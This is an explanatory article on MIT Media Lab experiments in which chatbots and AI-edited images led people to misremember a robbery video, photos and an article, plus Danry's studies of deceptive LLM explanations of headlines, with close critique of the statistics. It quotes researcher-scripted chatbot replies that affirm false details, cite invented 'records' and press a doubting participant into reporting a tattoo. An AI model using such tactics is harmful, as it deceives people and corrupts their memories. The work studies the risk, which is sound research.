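# Valdemar Danry and the MIT Media Lab studies of AI and false memories

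## False memories, the MIT project and Danry's connection to it

AI-Implanted False Memories is a project of the Media Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its three experiments, which appeared in 2024 and 2025, tested whether chatbots and AI-edited media make people misremember what they have seen or read. In each, participants exposed to misleading AI material gave more false answers about the original than participants who were not. Valdemar Danry, a graduate student at the Media Lab, belongs to Fluid Interfaces, the lab group behind the three papers. He did not write any of them, but he has run his own experiments on the related question of how AI changes what people believe about the news.

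A false memory is a recollection of something that did not happen or that happened differently. Nobody can inspect a recollection directly, so in these studies the term refers only to a defined kind of wrong answer on a memory test.

### The misinformation effect

The method comes from Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, who co-wrote all three papers. In 1974 Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars had been going, varying only the verb in the question. Students who read that the cars "smashed" into each other estimated an average of about 41 miles per hour, compared with about 32 for those who read that they "contacted" each other. But the verb could have changed the students' guesses without changing their memories, so Loftus and Palmer ran a second experiment. They asked people a week later whether they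 had seen broken glass in the film, which showed none. About a third of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 14% of those whose question had used "hit".

In 1975 Loftus tested questions that take a false detail for granted. Participants watched a short film of a car on a country road, and some of them then had to say how fast it was going when it passed the barn, although the film showed no barn. A week later about 17% of this group said they had seen one, compared with under 3% of the people whose question had left the barn out. Such a question misleads mainly through its grammar, because the person attends to the speed and accepts the barn without checking it. In the same year Loftus and Guido Zanni found that asking about "the" broken headlight drew more false reports than asking about "a" broken headlight. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*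 (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites Loftus and Zanni's paper as a precedent for its own questionnaire.

Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Misleading information that arrives after an event tends to change what people report about it. The usual explanation is source confusion, in which someone remembers a detail but mistakes where it came from. A person reads the question about the barn, briefly pictures a barn, and a week later remembers the image but assumes it came from the film. Chan and colleagues use this account to explain errors that grew over a week, and they cite earlier work in which repeating a suggestion in varied contexts made its origin harder to identify.

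Witnesses could give some of the same wrong answers without any change in memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that a witness who never noticed the detail may take the questioner's word for it, and that a witness who remembers correctly may still defer to someone who seems to know better. This objection still applies, and it matters more when the questioner claims some authority.

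Changing a detail of a memory is also less drastic than planting a whole event. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, which Loftus published with Jacqueline Pickrell in 1995, a quarter of participants reported a childhood episode that had never taken place. A larger replication in 2023 found 35%, and a pooled analysis of eight such implantation studies, with 423 participants, found 30.4%. *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which half the participants formed complete or partial false memories after seeing a doctored childhood photograph and doing guided imagery exercises across three interviews. That experiment needed people to edit the photograph, run the interviews and win the participants' trust. Pataranutaporn and colleagues argue for studying AI because software can now do this work cheaply and for very many people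 at once. Despite the word "implanted" in its name, however, the MIT project is closer to the experiments with the barn and the broken glass. It altered details of a film, a set of images and an article, and did not try to give anyone a memory of a new childhood episode.

### The three papers

The witness study came first, as a preprint in August 2024 by Samantha Chan, Pat Pataranutaporn, Aditya Suri, Wazeer Zulfikar, Pattie Maes and Loftus. It tested whether a chatbot in the role of a police interviewer could mislead mock witnesses, participants who watch a recorded crime and then answer questions about it. The chatbot ran on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from text and generates replies. A 2023 experiment by another group had already given some reason to expect an effect. In that experiment, a social robot fed people wrong words before a recognition test, and 77%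 of those words turned up as errors in what the participants remembered. Conversation with an LLM had not been tested. On its project page, the MIT Media Lab cites the witness paper only as a preprint.

The image study followed as a preprint in September 2024 and appeared in April 2025 at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Pataranutaporn is the first author, and the co-authors are Chayapatr Archiwaranguprok of the University of the Thai Chamber of Commerce, Chan, Loftus and Maes. The same five people wrote the article study, *Slip Through the Chat*, which they presented in March 2025 at IUI, a conference on intelligent user interfaces. Participants in that study read an article, and some then discussed it with a chatbot that mixed falsehoods into the conversation.

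Chan is listed first on the witness paper, although Flam, in the August 2025 Bloomberg column *AI doesn’t just lie — it can make you believe it*, calls Pataranutaporn the lead author of all three experiments.

### Danry's part

Danry's name is in none of these author lists. Author lists can contain mistakes, and one of Danry's own papers has a correction on its first page because a submission error left Maes out, so the contribution statement in the witness paper is better evidence. In it, Chan and colleagues credit Chan, Pataranutaporn and Suri with the idea and the design, the same three and Zulfikar with running the study and analysing the data, and Maes and Loftus with supervision. MIT Media Lab's *Valdemar Danry* page also includes none of the three memory papers among its eighteen publications, which range from a wearable reasoning aid in 2020 to a CHI paper in 2026.

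Danry's connection to the project is looser. Chan and colleagues thank the members of Fluid Interfaces for feedback without naming anyone. The witness paper and the image paper both cite a 2022 manuscript, with Danry as first author, which reported that deceptive AI systems that give explanations are "just as convincing" as honest ones. They cite it as background for the general point that AI models produce false information. The witness paper also cites *Living Memories* (2023), on AI-generated characters as digital mementos, where Danry is the second author after Pataranutaporn. The two have often written together, which may be why people associate Danry with the memory work. His research on deceptive explanations has a separate MIT Media Lab project page, *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation*.

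### His experiments on belief

That research led to a full paper at CHI in April 2025, the same meeting as the image study. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested whether a false explanation misleads people more than a false label alone. They had GPT-3, an early LLM, complete the sentences "This is TRUE because..." and "This is FALSE because..." for a set of real and fake headlines, and kept 28 headlines with one honest and one deceptive explanation each. In one fake headline, Planned Parenthood announced an "Abort-a-Palooza", which the deceptive explanation supported by mentioning a nationwide bus tour.

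The 589 American participants each rated 20 headlines on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw the AI's verdict, and could then revise the rating. About half of them saw only a label and the rest saw a label with an explanation. For everyone, roughly half of the verdicts were deceptive. (In a preprint of the same experiment, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, give a total of 1,192 participants, because they include a group that judged trivia statements.)

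A false label alone raised belief in fake headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in the fake headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in the true ones by a further 0.72. Danry and colleagues also found that participants believed fake headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no detectable protection. People who called themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, slightly easier to fool with a deceptive explanation of a fake one.

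The claim in the paper's title, that deceptive explanations change minds more than honest ones, has weaker support. It relies on an analysis that the researchers had not preregistered and a measure that counts how far a rating moved in either direction. Someone who already rates a true headline at 4 can move up only one point when the AI agrees, but down three when it disagrees. If participants started out mostly right, deceptive explanations had more room to change their ratings than honest ones did. The comparison between labels and explanations does not have this problem.

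Danry's later experiment used AI to correct beliefs rather than distort them. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study of 67 people. Danry is joint first author of the paper, which appeared at CHI in 2026. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, each participant judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, judged them again, and finally judged new items alone.

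Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points after the conversations. On new items judged without help, it was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and nearly all of the fall was on fake items. Rani and colleagues interpret this as a sign of dependence on the AI. The fall is weak evidence of lost skill, however, because accuracy at the start of each session, before any contact with the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points over the month, a drop that chance could explain. Tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session could account for some of the rest. The study had no group that did the same task without AI, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations without one.

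### Belief about a headline, memory of an event

In both experiments, people judged claims they couldn't check against their own experience. Someone who has never heard of the bus tour, and gets a confident verdict from what looks like a fact-checker, has some reason to move the slider. If the verdict is wrong, the fault lies with the source, and a better source can in principle correct it. A witness, however, saw the answer on the screen, and nothing a questioner mentions afterwards has any bearing on what they saw. If they accept the suggestion anyway, they may remember it as something they saw rather than something they were told.

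Pataranutaporn made a similar point to Flam. A forger might have to build a fake New York Times website to deceive someone about the present, but could deceive them about the past just by convincing them that they once read something there. "People don't usually question their own memory," he said. Pataranutaporn and colleagues go further and describe false memories as more resistant to correction than ordinary misinformation. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test it, and ordinary misinformation is also hard to correct. Rani and colleagues review decades of work on the "continued influence effect", in which false claims continue to affect people's reasoning after a retraction.

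The two kinds of experiment also overlap more than their definitions suggest. A memory test might ask, "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" A participant who has no memory of the arrival but has just heard a police chatbot mention the car can answer yes because they believe the chatbot. In the data, that answer looks the same as a false memory. McCloskey and Zaragoza raised this objection long ago, and it applies to any study that infers memory from answers to questions.

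Danry has mentioned false memories in print, in a single sentence of the 2025 paper. The passage discusses a technique from his earlier work, in which an AI system turns its explanation into a question so that users have to reason for themselves. In a 2023 experiment, this helped people spot logically flawed statements. Danry and colleagues warn that a deceptive system could also use the technique, and that its misleading questions "could lead to false memories". They cite the witness study as evidence.

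## The chatbot that questioned mock witnesses

For the witness study, Chan and colleagues recruited 200 English-speaking adults through the online research platform Prolific and told them only that the study was about what happens when people watch footage of a crime. The participants then watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of a real armed robbery at a supermarket, with no option to pause. Next they rated their mood and played Pac-Man for two and a half minutes, so that some time passed before they answered questions about the robbery.

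The researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four conditions. The control group answered no questions at this stage. The survey group filled in an online form with 25 yes-or-no questions about the video. The pre-scripted chatbot group got the same questions in a chat window, from what the researchers introduced as an AI police chatbot. It moved on after each answer without comment. The generative chatbot group had the same introduction and questions, but GPT-4 also responded to the answers.

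Five of the 25 questions were misleading in the same way as Loftus's question about the barn. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. The others mentioned a knife, a backpack for the cash, a brown hoodie and a tattoo.

After a second short break, all four groups took a memory test with 25 new questions. Five of these, the critical items, asked directly about the false details, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?" Participants answered on a scale from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and the researchers counted any answer above 4 on a critical item as a false memory. About a week later, 194 of the 200 participants retook the test online.

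### The instructions to GPT-4

Chan and colleagues, not GPT-4, wrote the misleading questions and the false details in them, and their prompt told GPT-4 to treat the false answers as correct. When a participant went along with a false detail, GPT-4 had to reply, in at most 60 words, that the answer was "in line with the evidence" or something similar, and when a participant contradicted it, GPT-4 had to say that the answer was "not in line with the evidence" or "not consistent with what most people said". To make the replies less repetitive, the software varied the prompt at random, sometimes asking GPT-4 to stress how important a detail was and more often asking it to elaborate.

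One participant answered yes to the question about the security camera. The chatbot said this was correct and praised the participant's attention to detail. It repeated that the robbers had dropped off a car there, and added that the camera had probably filmed the vehicle and perhaps the robbers' faces. The question had mentioned the car only in passing, but the chatbot now treated it as evidence in a police investigation.

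The chatbot also challenged people who had doubts. Another misleading question was whether a customer got down on the ground when "the robber with the tattoo" threatened them. None of the robbers had a tattoo. When one participant typed that they weren't sure there was such a robber, the chatbot replied that this did not match "the records we have", that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that only a small percentage of people had noticed it. On the memory test, the same participant reported seeing a tattoo.

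Chan and colleagues describe sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with their users, as a critical factor in their results. The tattoo exchange does not fit that description, because the participant was right to hesitate and the chatbot disagreed. The researchers had scripted the chatbot to agree with people who accepted the false details and contradict people who didn't. The experiment therefore tests a chatbot deliberately set up to mislead, and does not estimate how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead a witness by accident.

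### False answers at once and a week later

The table gives the average number of false memories per person, out of a possible five, and the same figure as a percentage of answers to critical items.

| Condition | Immediate test | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 (10.8%) | 1.02 (20.4%) |
| Survey | 1.08 (21.6%) | 1.46 (29.2%) |
| Pre-scripted chatbot | 1.34 (26.8%) | 1.42 (28.4%) |
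| Generative chatbot | 1.82 (36.4%) | 1.84 (36.8%) |

On the immediate test, people who had talked to the generative chatbot had about 3.4 times as many false memories as the control group and 1.7 times as many as the survey group. Chan and colleagues found that all three kinds of questioning produced significantly more false memories than no questioning, and that the generative chatbot produced significantly more than either the survey or the pre-scripted chatbot.

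The 36.4% figure is a share of answers, although the paper's results section calls it a share of "users". Fifty people each answered five critical items, and 91 of the 250 answers were false. The figure does not show how many people were misled at least once. The chatbot was not responsible for all 91 false answers, since the control group gave 27 out of 250 without hearing any misleading questions. The difference between the two groups, about 26 percentage points, is a better estimate of the chatbot's effect.

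The gap between the two chatbots matters most for any claim about LLMs, but it is the least secure of the significant results. It passed the usual 5% threshold (p = 0.04) after a fairly lenient correction for making six comparisons. It would not have passed under the stricter Bonferroni correction, which the paper names in its methods section. But Chan and colleagues had predicted in their preregistration that the generative chatbot would mislead people more than the pre-scripted one, so the Bonferroni correction may be too strict.

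A week later the generative chatbot group had only 1.8 times as many false memories as the control group. Its average had hardly changed, but the control group's had nearly doubled, and the survey group's had also risen significantly. The generative chatbot group still differed significantly from the control group, but no longer from the survey group (p = 0.15) or the pre-scripted chatbot group (p = 0.10). The three kinds of questioning may still have differed in how harmful they were. The generative group's average was about 0.4 higher than the other two, and with fewer than 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real difference of that size. But the evidence that an LLM chatbot misleads people more than a plain questionnaire comes from a test participants took minutes after the questioning.

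Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others, because the average number stayed the same over the week. A constant average is weak support for this, since some people could have dropped a false detail while others picked one up. Chan and colleagues attribute the rise in the control group to source confusion, but that group had come across the car or the tattoo only in the first memory test. Being asked "Did you see one of the robbers having a tattoo?" may have worked as a mild suggestion, and a week of forgetting may have made people more willing to guess yes.

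On the immediate test, participants tended to have more false memories if they had less experience with chatbots, more experience with AI in general, or more interest in crime investigations. Trust in the AI, age, gender and education made no detectable difference. The last three were the factors in the preregistered hypothesis, which the researchers nonetheless say their findings support. In the published model, they also did not test whether any of these traits mattered more with one kind of interviewer than another, so the results don't show who is especially vulnerable to chatbots.

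### The confidence score

Chan and colleagues also report that confidence in false memories was about twice as high with the generative chatbot as in the control group, averaging 1.02 and 0.475 on a scale from 0 to 3. They calculated the score by subtracting 4 from the participant's answer on a seven-point scale, so an answer of 5 on a critical item scores 1 and an answer of 7 ("definitely yes") scores 3.

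A counted false memory therefore never scores below 1. The averages for the control group (0.475), the survey group (0.84) and the pre-scripted chatbot group (0.81) are all below 1, so they must include zeros, which can only come from people or answers without a counted false memory. A group with more false memories will have fewer zeros, and so a higher average, even if nobody in it feels any surer. For example, if everyone with a false memory answers 6, a group where a quarter of people have one will average 0.5 and a group where half do will average 1.0, although the misled people in both groups are equally confident.

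So the doubling partly measures the number of false memories again. Averaging only the answers that counted as false memories would have avoided this problem, and other researchers could still do so because Chan and colleagues have published their raw data.

Even on the score as it stands, the three questioned groups did not differ significantly on the immediate test. A week later, the generative chatbot group averaged 1.12, significantly more than the control group (0.68) and the pre-scripted chatbot group (0.79), while the difference from the survey group (0.78) narrowly missed significance. Confidence in true memories was about the same in all four groups on both tests. Chan and colleagues infer from this that the questioning affected the details it targeted but not the rest of the memory.

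### The LLM or its feedback

The survey and the pre-scripted chatbot asked the same questions, but only the chatbot came with a chat window and a connection to the police. The difference in false memories between them was not statistically significant (p = 0.59). Chan and colleagues suggest that chatting is more engaging than filling in a form and so fixes the misinformation more firmly in memory. They support this by saying that both chatbots produced significantly more false memories than the survey, but in their own comparison only the generative chatbot did.

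The questions were the same in all three conditions, and the generative chatbot differed from the pre-scripted one only in how it replied to each answer. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune*, quoted by MIT News, misunderstood this and thought that the chatbot's power came from its ability "to shape each question based on the previous answers".

Those replies contained confirmatory feedback, meaning remarks by an interviewer that a witness's answer is right or fits the evidence. Psychologists already knew that such feedback distorts memory. In an experiment that Maria Zaragoza and colleagues published in 2001, people watched a video, and an interviewer then pressed them to answer questions about events that never happened in it, which forced them to invent answers. The interviewer confirmed some of these answers and responded neutrally to others. Confirmation made people more likely to later remember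 the invented events as real, and more confident about them. Chan and colleagues cite this experiment as a likely explanation for their result.

Loftus gave a similar explanation in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, describing two techniques that don't require an LLM. "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them," she said, and positive feedback makes them more likely to accept an answer whether or not it is true. She also called slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question one of the most powerful ways for a human or an AI to manipulate memory.

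The study cannot separate the effect of the LLM from the effect of its feedback, because no human interviewer or fixed script gave the same feedback. A script would have been easy to write. The five misleading questions called for a yes or a no, so three prepared replies to each, for "yes", "no" and "not sure", would have covered nearly every answer. If a chatbot with those fifteen replies had misled people as often as GPT-4 did, the LLM would have added nothing. The study also did not test an LLM that asked neutral questions or responded without taking sides, so the results do not show that talking to an LLM is itself a risk to memory. Chatbots can also be designed to help memory. Dando and Adam (2025) developed one for taking witnesses' first accounts, which they describe in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*.

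Besides giving feedback, the replies repeated the false detail, often embellished it, and mentioned records and other witnesses. Any of these could have contributed, and the design does not show how much each one did. GPT-4 may also have done some things better than a script would, such as working a participant's own doubts into its reply about the tattoo. That would make it a more flexible way to deliver misleading feedback, and the study gives some reason to worry about it. But the paper's title, which says that conversational AI "amplifies" false memories, claims more than the comparison supports.

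### Accepted suggestions and changed memories

McCloskey and Zaragoza's objection applies to the participant who reported a tattoo. That person may have come to remember one, or may only have decided that the police records were more reliable than a glimpse of a silent video.

Loftus and Hoffman (1989), in *Misinformation and Memory*, explain the objection with a story. Mike sees a robber take a hammer from a hardware store. Another customer, Maria, tells him she saw the robber take a screwdriver. When the police ask Mike whether it was a hammer or a screwdriver, he says a screwdriver. He may never have noticed the tool and be repeating what Maria said. He may remember the hammer but trust Maria's memory more than his own, or he may be guessing. He has lost something he once had only if Maria's remark weakened or altered his memory of the hammer.

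McCloskey and Zaragoza designed a test to isolate this last possibility. In Mike's case, the police would ask whether the tool was a hammer or a wrench. Maria's answer, the screwdriver, is not an option, so he should choose the hammer if he still remembers it. If her remark had damaged the memory, misled people should choose the hammer less often than people who had heard nothing about a screwdriver. In their experiments, misled people did about as well as the others, so McCloskey and Zaragoza concluded that there was no need to assume any damage to the original memory.

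*The Fate of Memory* (Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar, 1985), the first reply, accepted that this was plausible but questioned whether the new test was adequate. Better evidence came in 1989 from two sets of experiments that asked a separate yes-or-no question about each object. In both, misled people were less likely to recognise the object they had really seen. One of the researchers, Robert Belli, estimated that misinformation had reduced true memory of the original object by about a fifth.

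Loftus and Hoffman accepted that in most misinformation experiments people mainly adopt a suggestion about something they do not remember, and that damage to an existing memory plays a smaller part. But they argued that adopting a suggestion can still create a new memory that feels as real as a memory of something the person saw. They pointed out that misled people chose the false object quickly and with high confidence, unlike people who are guessing. This is a good argument against guessing but a weaker one against trust, because someone who is sure that Maria got it right could also answer quickly and confidently. The witness study helps even less here, because its confidence score depends partly on the number of false memories.

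All five critical items in the witness study were about the suggested detail itself, as in the original version of the hammer test. In principle, people who had only heard about the car from the chatbot should answer no to a question that begins "Did you see". But the test had no question about where they had learned of the car, and no item that let them choose between the true detail and a new false one.

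The one-week test makes it less likely that simple compliance explains the whole effect. Participants recalled the video in a separate survey, without the chatbot. They had less reason to say yes out of politeness or to avoid contradicting an interviewer, yet the generative chatbot group gave as many false answers as before. The test does not rule out trust, because a person can remember for a week that the police chatbot mentioned a car and still believe it. Some people may also have remembered their earlier answers, since the questions were identical.

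Researchers can also investigate this by telling people that they have been misled and then testing them again. Blank and Launay, in *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, pooled 25 studies that gave people such a warning after the misinformation. On average, the warnings reduced the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size, but the results varied widely, and in some studies most of the effect remained. People who drop a false detail after a warning can probably still separate what they saw from what someone told them. Chan and colleagues gave no such warning before either test, so it is unclear how many participants who reported a car or a tattoo would have kept their answers after learning that the chatbot's evidence was invented.

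## AI-edited pictures and a chatbot that slipped in falsehoods

In the image study, the false details came only from pictures. There was no interviewer, so participants could not have given false answers just to defer to one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues recruited 200 US adults, aged 20 to 73, and told them they would look at some images, then at "filtered" versions of the same images, and then give feedback on the filter.

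Participants had two minutes to swipe through 24 photographs, about five seconds each. The set mixed personal pictures, news photos of politicians and documentary images such as a portrait of an astronaut. After playing Pac-Man for two minutes, participants saw a second set, which depended on their group. The control group saw the same 24 photos again. Another group saw the set after the researchers had altered 12 of the photos with Adobe Photoshop's AI tools. The remaining two groups saw five-second videos that the researchers made with Luma's Dream Machine, a program that animates still images. One group saw videos of the original photos and the other saw videos of the edited set.

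The edits changed a woman's expression and a runner's ethnicity, removed melting ice, and added a stop sign and a military vehicle. Participants answered one question about each photo, such as "Did you remember seeing military presence in the picture?", shown next to a copy of the photo with the relevant part masked. They could agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers counted every wrong answer as a false memory.

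In the witness study, the false answer to a critical item was always yes. In this study, the researchers balanced questions about things they had added, where the false answer was yes, with questions about things they had removed, where it was no, so a general tendency to say yes cannot explain the results.

### Errors about the edited photos

The table covers the 12 photos that had an edited version.

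| Second set | False memories out of 12 | Compared with control | Confidence in false memories (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos (control) | 2.27 | | 4.54 |
| AI-edited photos | 3.77 | 1.67 times | 5.03 |
| AI videos of original photos | 2.84 | 1.25 times | 4.38 |
| AI videos of edited photos | 4.64 | 2.05 times | 5.41 |

Both groups that saw edited material had significantly more false memories than the control group. The group that saw videos of the original photos did not, although Flam reports a significant increase for "any level of AI manipulation".

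Pataranutaporn and colleagues also conclude that turning an edited photo into a video makes it more misleading. The average rose from 3.77 to 4.64, but this difference is not among the significant ones they list. The drop in correct answers, from 6.47 with edited photos to 5.26 with videos of them (p = 0.008), is better evidence. The researchers also calculated a combined score by adding a participant's confidence in each correct answer and subtracting it for each false one. The control group averaged 32 out of a possible 84. The group that saw videos of edited photos averaged 3, so their confidence in false answers almost cancelled out their confidence in correct ones.

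The other 12 photos served as a check. All four groups saw these without edits, though two groups saw them as videos, and the groups did not differ detectably in their errors or confidence. This makes it unlikely that the people who saw edited photos simply had worse memories or paid less attention.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the control group saw the true details twice, while the edited groups saw them only once. On the second viewing, someone in the control group could notice part of a street scene they had missed the first time. Some of the gap between 2.27 and 3.77 may therefore come from this extra practice rather than from harm done by the edits. A group that saw the originals once and nothing afterwards would have separated the two effects.

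The two sets were also easy to mix up. Participants saw 48 pictures within a few minutes, many of them nearly identical, and they expected to give feedback on a filter, so they had little reason to keep the sets apart. A participant might remember the military vehicle clearly but not which set it was in. Such source confusion could cause real trouble outside the laboratory, but this procedure made it unusually likely. Some participants may also have misunderstood the question. One of the paper's sample questions refers to "the original picture", but the one about the military refers only to "the picture", which a hurried participant could take to mean either version.

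In an exploratory analysis, the researchers compared edits to people, objects and surroundings. They write in the preprint that videos of edited surroundings produced 2.2 times as many false memories as the control condition, the largest relative increase. But by their own averages, false answers about surroundings rose from 9.5% to 33.3%, or 3.5 times as many. False answers about people rose from 19.0% to 45.3%, and those about objects from 15.6% to 36.7%, both a little over twice as many.

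Edits to surroundings therefore did produce the largest relative increase in errors, but relative increases look large when the starting number is small. The percentages are consistent with three pictures in each category, in which case the control group's 9.5% would be just 14 wrong answers. In percentage points, edits to people added slightly more errors (26) than edits to surroundings (24). This is weak support for the researchers' suggestion that memory for surroundings is especially easy to distort.

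Younger participants had more false memories. Each additional year of age was associated with 0.031 fewer, or about one fewer over thirty years. Pataranutaporn and colleagues call the effect small and suggest that younger people may be less wary of AI-edited media because they see so much of it. Their other results don't support this explanation, since neither familiarity with AI filters nor distrust of official information made a detectable difference. The published model also doesn't test whether age mattered more for edited photos than for unedited ones, so younger people may just have made more mistakes in every group.

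Everyone took the test a few minutes after a single brief exposure, so the experiment cannot show whether the false memories lasted. The photos also weren't from the participants' own lives, whereas the researchers worry about people who edit their own photos and later remember the edited versions. They also suggest that therapists might one day use the same process to soften traumatic memories. Someone who was at a wedding remembers far more of it than a stranger who saw one photo for five seconds, and might be harder to mislead. But they might also look at the edited photo for years while the original memory fades.

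### The label on the pictures

The second set of pictures carried the label "AI-enhanced image" in every group. False memories increased anyway, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues conclude that passive labels may not be enough to protect people. The label may still have reduced the effect, but there is no way to tell because no group saw the edited pictures without it.

The label was also a poor warning. The control group's unaltered photos had the same label, and nobody told participants what had changed in the edited ones. The word "enhanced" suggests brighter colours more than an added military vehicle. Co-author Samantha Chan suggested a more explicit label, telling New Scientist, in comments quoted by MIT News, that people should at least get a tag saying "this was a doctored photo".

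The wording of a label seems to affect belief. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025) showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images, either with or without a label. Every label they tested reduced belief in the post's claims. In their first experiment, labeling the image as AI-generated lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and labeling it as manipulated lowered belief by 0.27, though neither effect was large. The "AI-generated" label also had little influence on whether people said they would share or like the post.

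These experiments did not test memory, and a label that makes people doubt a picture today may not stop them from misremembering it later. Psychologists have described a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message but forget why they discounted it. If people forget the label sooner than the picture, a test taken a few minutes later will make the label look more useful than it is.

Some people also rely on material they know is fake. In *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky showed participants deepfakes, which are AI-made videos of people doing or saying things they never did. In these videos, people confessed to crimes or moral transgressions. Many participants relied on the confessions when judging guilt, even after a warning that the videos were fake. This study also measured judgement rather than memory.

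### Deepfakes compared with plain text

Pataranutaporn and colleagues could have made the same edits by hand. Earlier experiments had used doctored photos to change what people remembered about the 1989 Tiananmen Square protest and a 2003 anti-war protest in Rome. The new study had no group that saw hand-edited photos and no group that only read a false description of the pictures, so its results do not show whether AI, or even a picture, was needed to produce the effect.

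Research on deepfakes has compared pictures with words more directly. In *Face/Off*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2023) told 436 people about six film remakes. Two were invented, including a version of *The Matrix* starring Will Smith. Participants read a short description of each film and also watched a clip for half of them. The clips for the invented films were deepfakes. Participants then said whether they had seen each remake.

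On average, 49% of participants "remembered" an invented film, and the deepfakes made no significant difference. The *Matrix* remake was "remembered" by 39% of those who saw a deepfake and 45% of those who only read text, while the figures for an invented *Captain Marvel* remake were 75% and 70%. The researchers counted anyone who said they had seen clips of the film or had merely heard of it. Every participant also read about the film before answering, so the 49% is not an estimate of how many people the experiment misled. But the lack of a difference is more convincing because the broad measure should have favoured the deepfakes, since people who had just watched a clip could truthfully say they had seen one.

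Many of these memories were probably not very firm. When the researchers told participants that some of the films might be fake, they rated the invented ones at about 30 on a scale from 0 (definitely not real) to 100 (definitely real), compared with 66 for the real ones. The ratings for invented films were about the same with and without a deepfake.

Murphy and colleagues suggest that text can mislead people as much as video because readers have to imagine the scene, which a video would show them, and may later mistake what they imagined for a memory. They cite an earlier experiment about a childhood balloon ride that never happened. In that experiment, 80% of people who read a false story about the ride formed a false memory, compared with 50% of those who saw a doctored photo.

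Some evidence favours video over text. Murphy and colleagues also describe a 2010 experiment in which some people saw a doctored video of another participant cheating at a gambling task, while others were only told that such a video existed. Those who saw the video were three times as likely to sign a statement that they had witnessed the cheating. But being told about a video is a weak form of suggestion, and a detailed written account might have had more effect.

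Little research has tested how deepfakes affect memory. In *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, Ching, Twomey and colleagues (2025) searched the literature up to April 2024 and found 22 relevant papers, only two of which tested memory. Both compared deepfakes with text, and neither found that deepfakes planted more false memories. Gillian Murphy led both experiments and co-wrote the review, so separate groups have not yet confirmed this result. None of the 22 papers included a delayed test.

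*An Average Joe, a Laptop, and a Dream* (2025), a later experiment with 443 people, had a similar outcome. Homemade deepfakes of invented political scandals planted false memories and in some cases lowered people's stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but were not consistently more effective than text. Realism may matter more for belief. In *People are more susceptible to misinformation with realistic AI-synthesized images* (2025), Guo, Zhong and Hu found that people believed false headlines more when the accompanying AI image looked realistic and seemed to provide evidence.

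The deepfake experiments used invented films and events, while the image study changed details of pictures that people had seen. Pictures might be better than words at planting false details like these, because a viewer can take in an altered background without paying attention to it, whereas a written description has to mention the military vehicle, which gives the reader a chance to object. Testing this would require only one more group, which would read about the false details instead of seeing them. For now there is no good evidence that AI-made pictures distort memory more than words do, although AI does make convincing pictures much cheaper to produce.

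### False claims in a discussion of an article

The article study again used a chatbot, but without the police setting. In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, Hedrih (2026) reports that 180 people each read one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. They then did a short filler task, after which the researchers randomly assigned them to five groups of 36.

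The control group went straight on to the test. Two groups read a summary of the article by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and two discussed the article with it. In each pair, GPT-4o gave one group only accurate information and mixed in false points for the other. In the test, participants answered yes, no or unsure to whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article, and rated their confidence. Ten were real key points and five were false.

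People who had talked to the misleading chatbot gave the most false answers of the five groups and recognised the fewest real points. *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers?*, an anonymous blog post about the study, reports that they had 2.92 times as many false memories as the control group. The test had only five false points, so this increase could amount to one or two extra errors per person.

The misleading summary had a weaker effect. Pataranutaporn and colleagues write in their abstract that it "increased false memory occurrence", but according to Hedrih the difference from the control group was small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4o wrote the summaries too, so the study compared two uses of the same model, although the MIT Media Lab project page describes it as comparing chatbots with "traditional text-based misinformation delivery methods".

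The honest chatbot was a control that the witness study lacked. People who talked to it had fewer false memories than those who talked to the misleading one, so the effect required the falsehoods and not just conversation with an LLM.

In one example of these falsehoods from the blog post, the chatbot was discussing the shoplifting article and mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for funding surveillance. It then asked what the participant thought about the balance between security and privacy. This works much like Loftus's question about the barn.

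A summary may have misled people less because it can contain the same claim without requiring an answer. Simpler explanations are that a discussion may take longer than reading a summary, and that a chatbot can return to the same false point several times. The study also didn't test a human discussion partner or a chatbot with a fixed script, so it cannot show that an LLM was needed to introduce the falsehoods.

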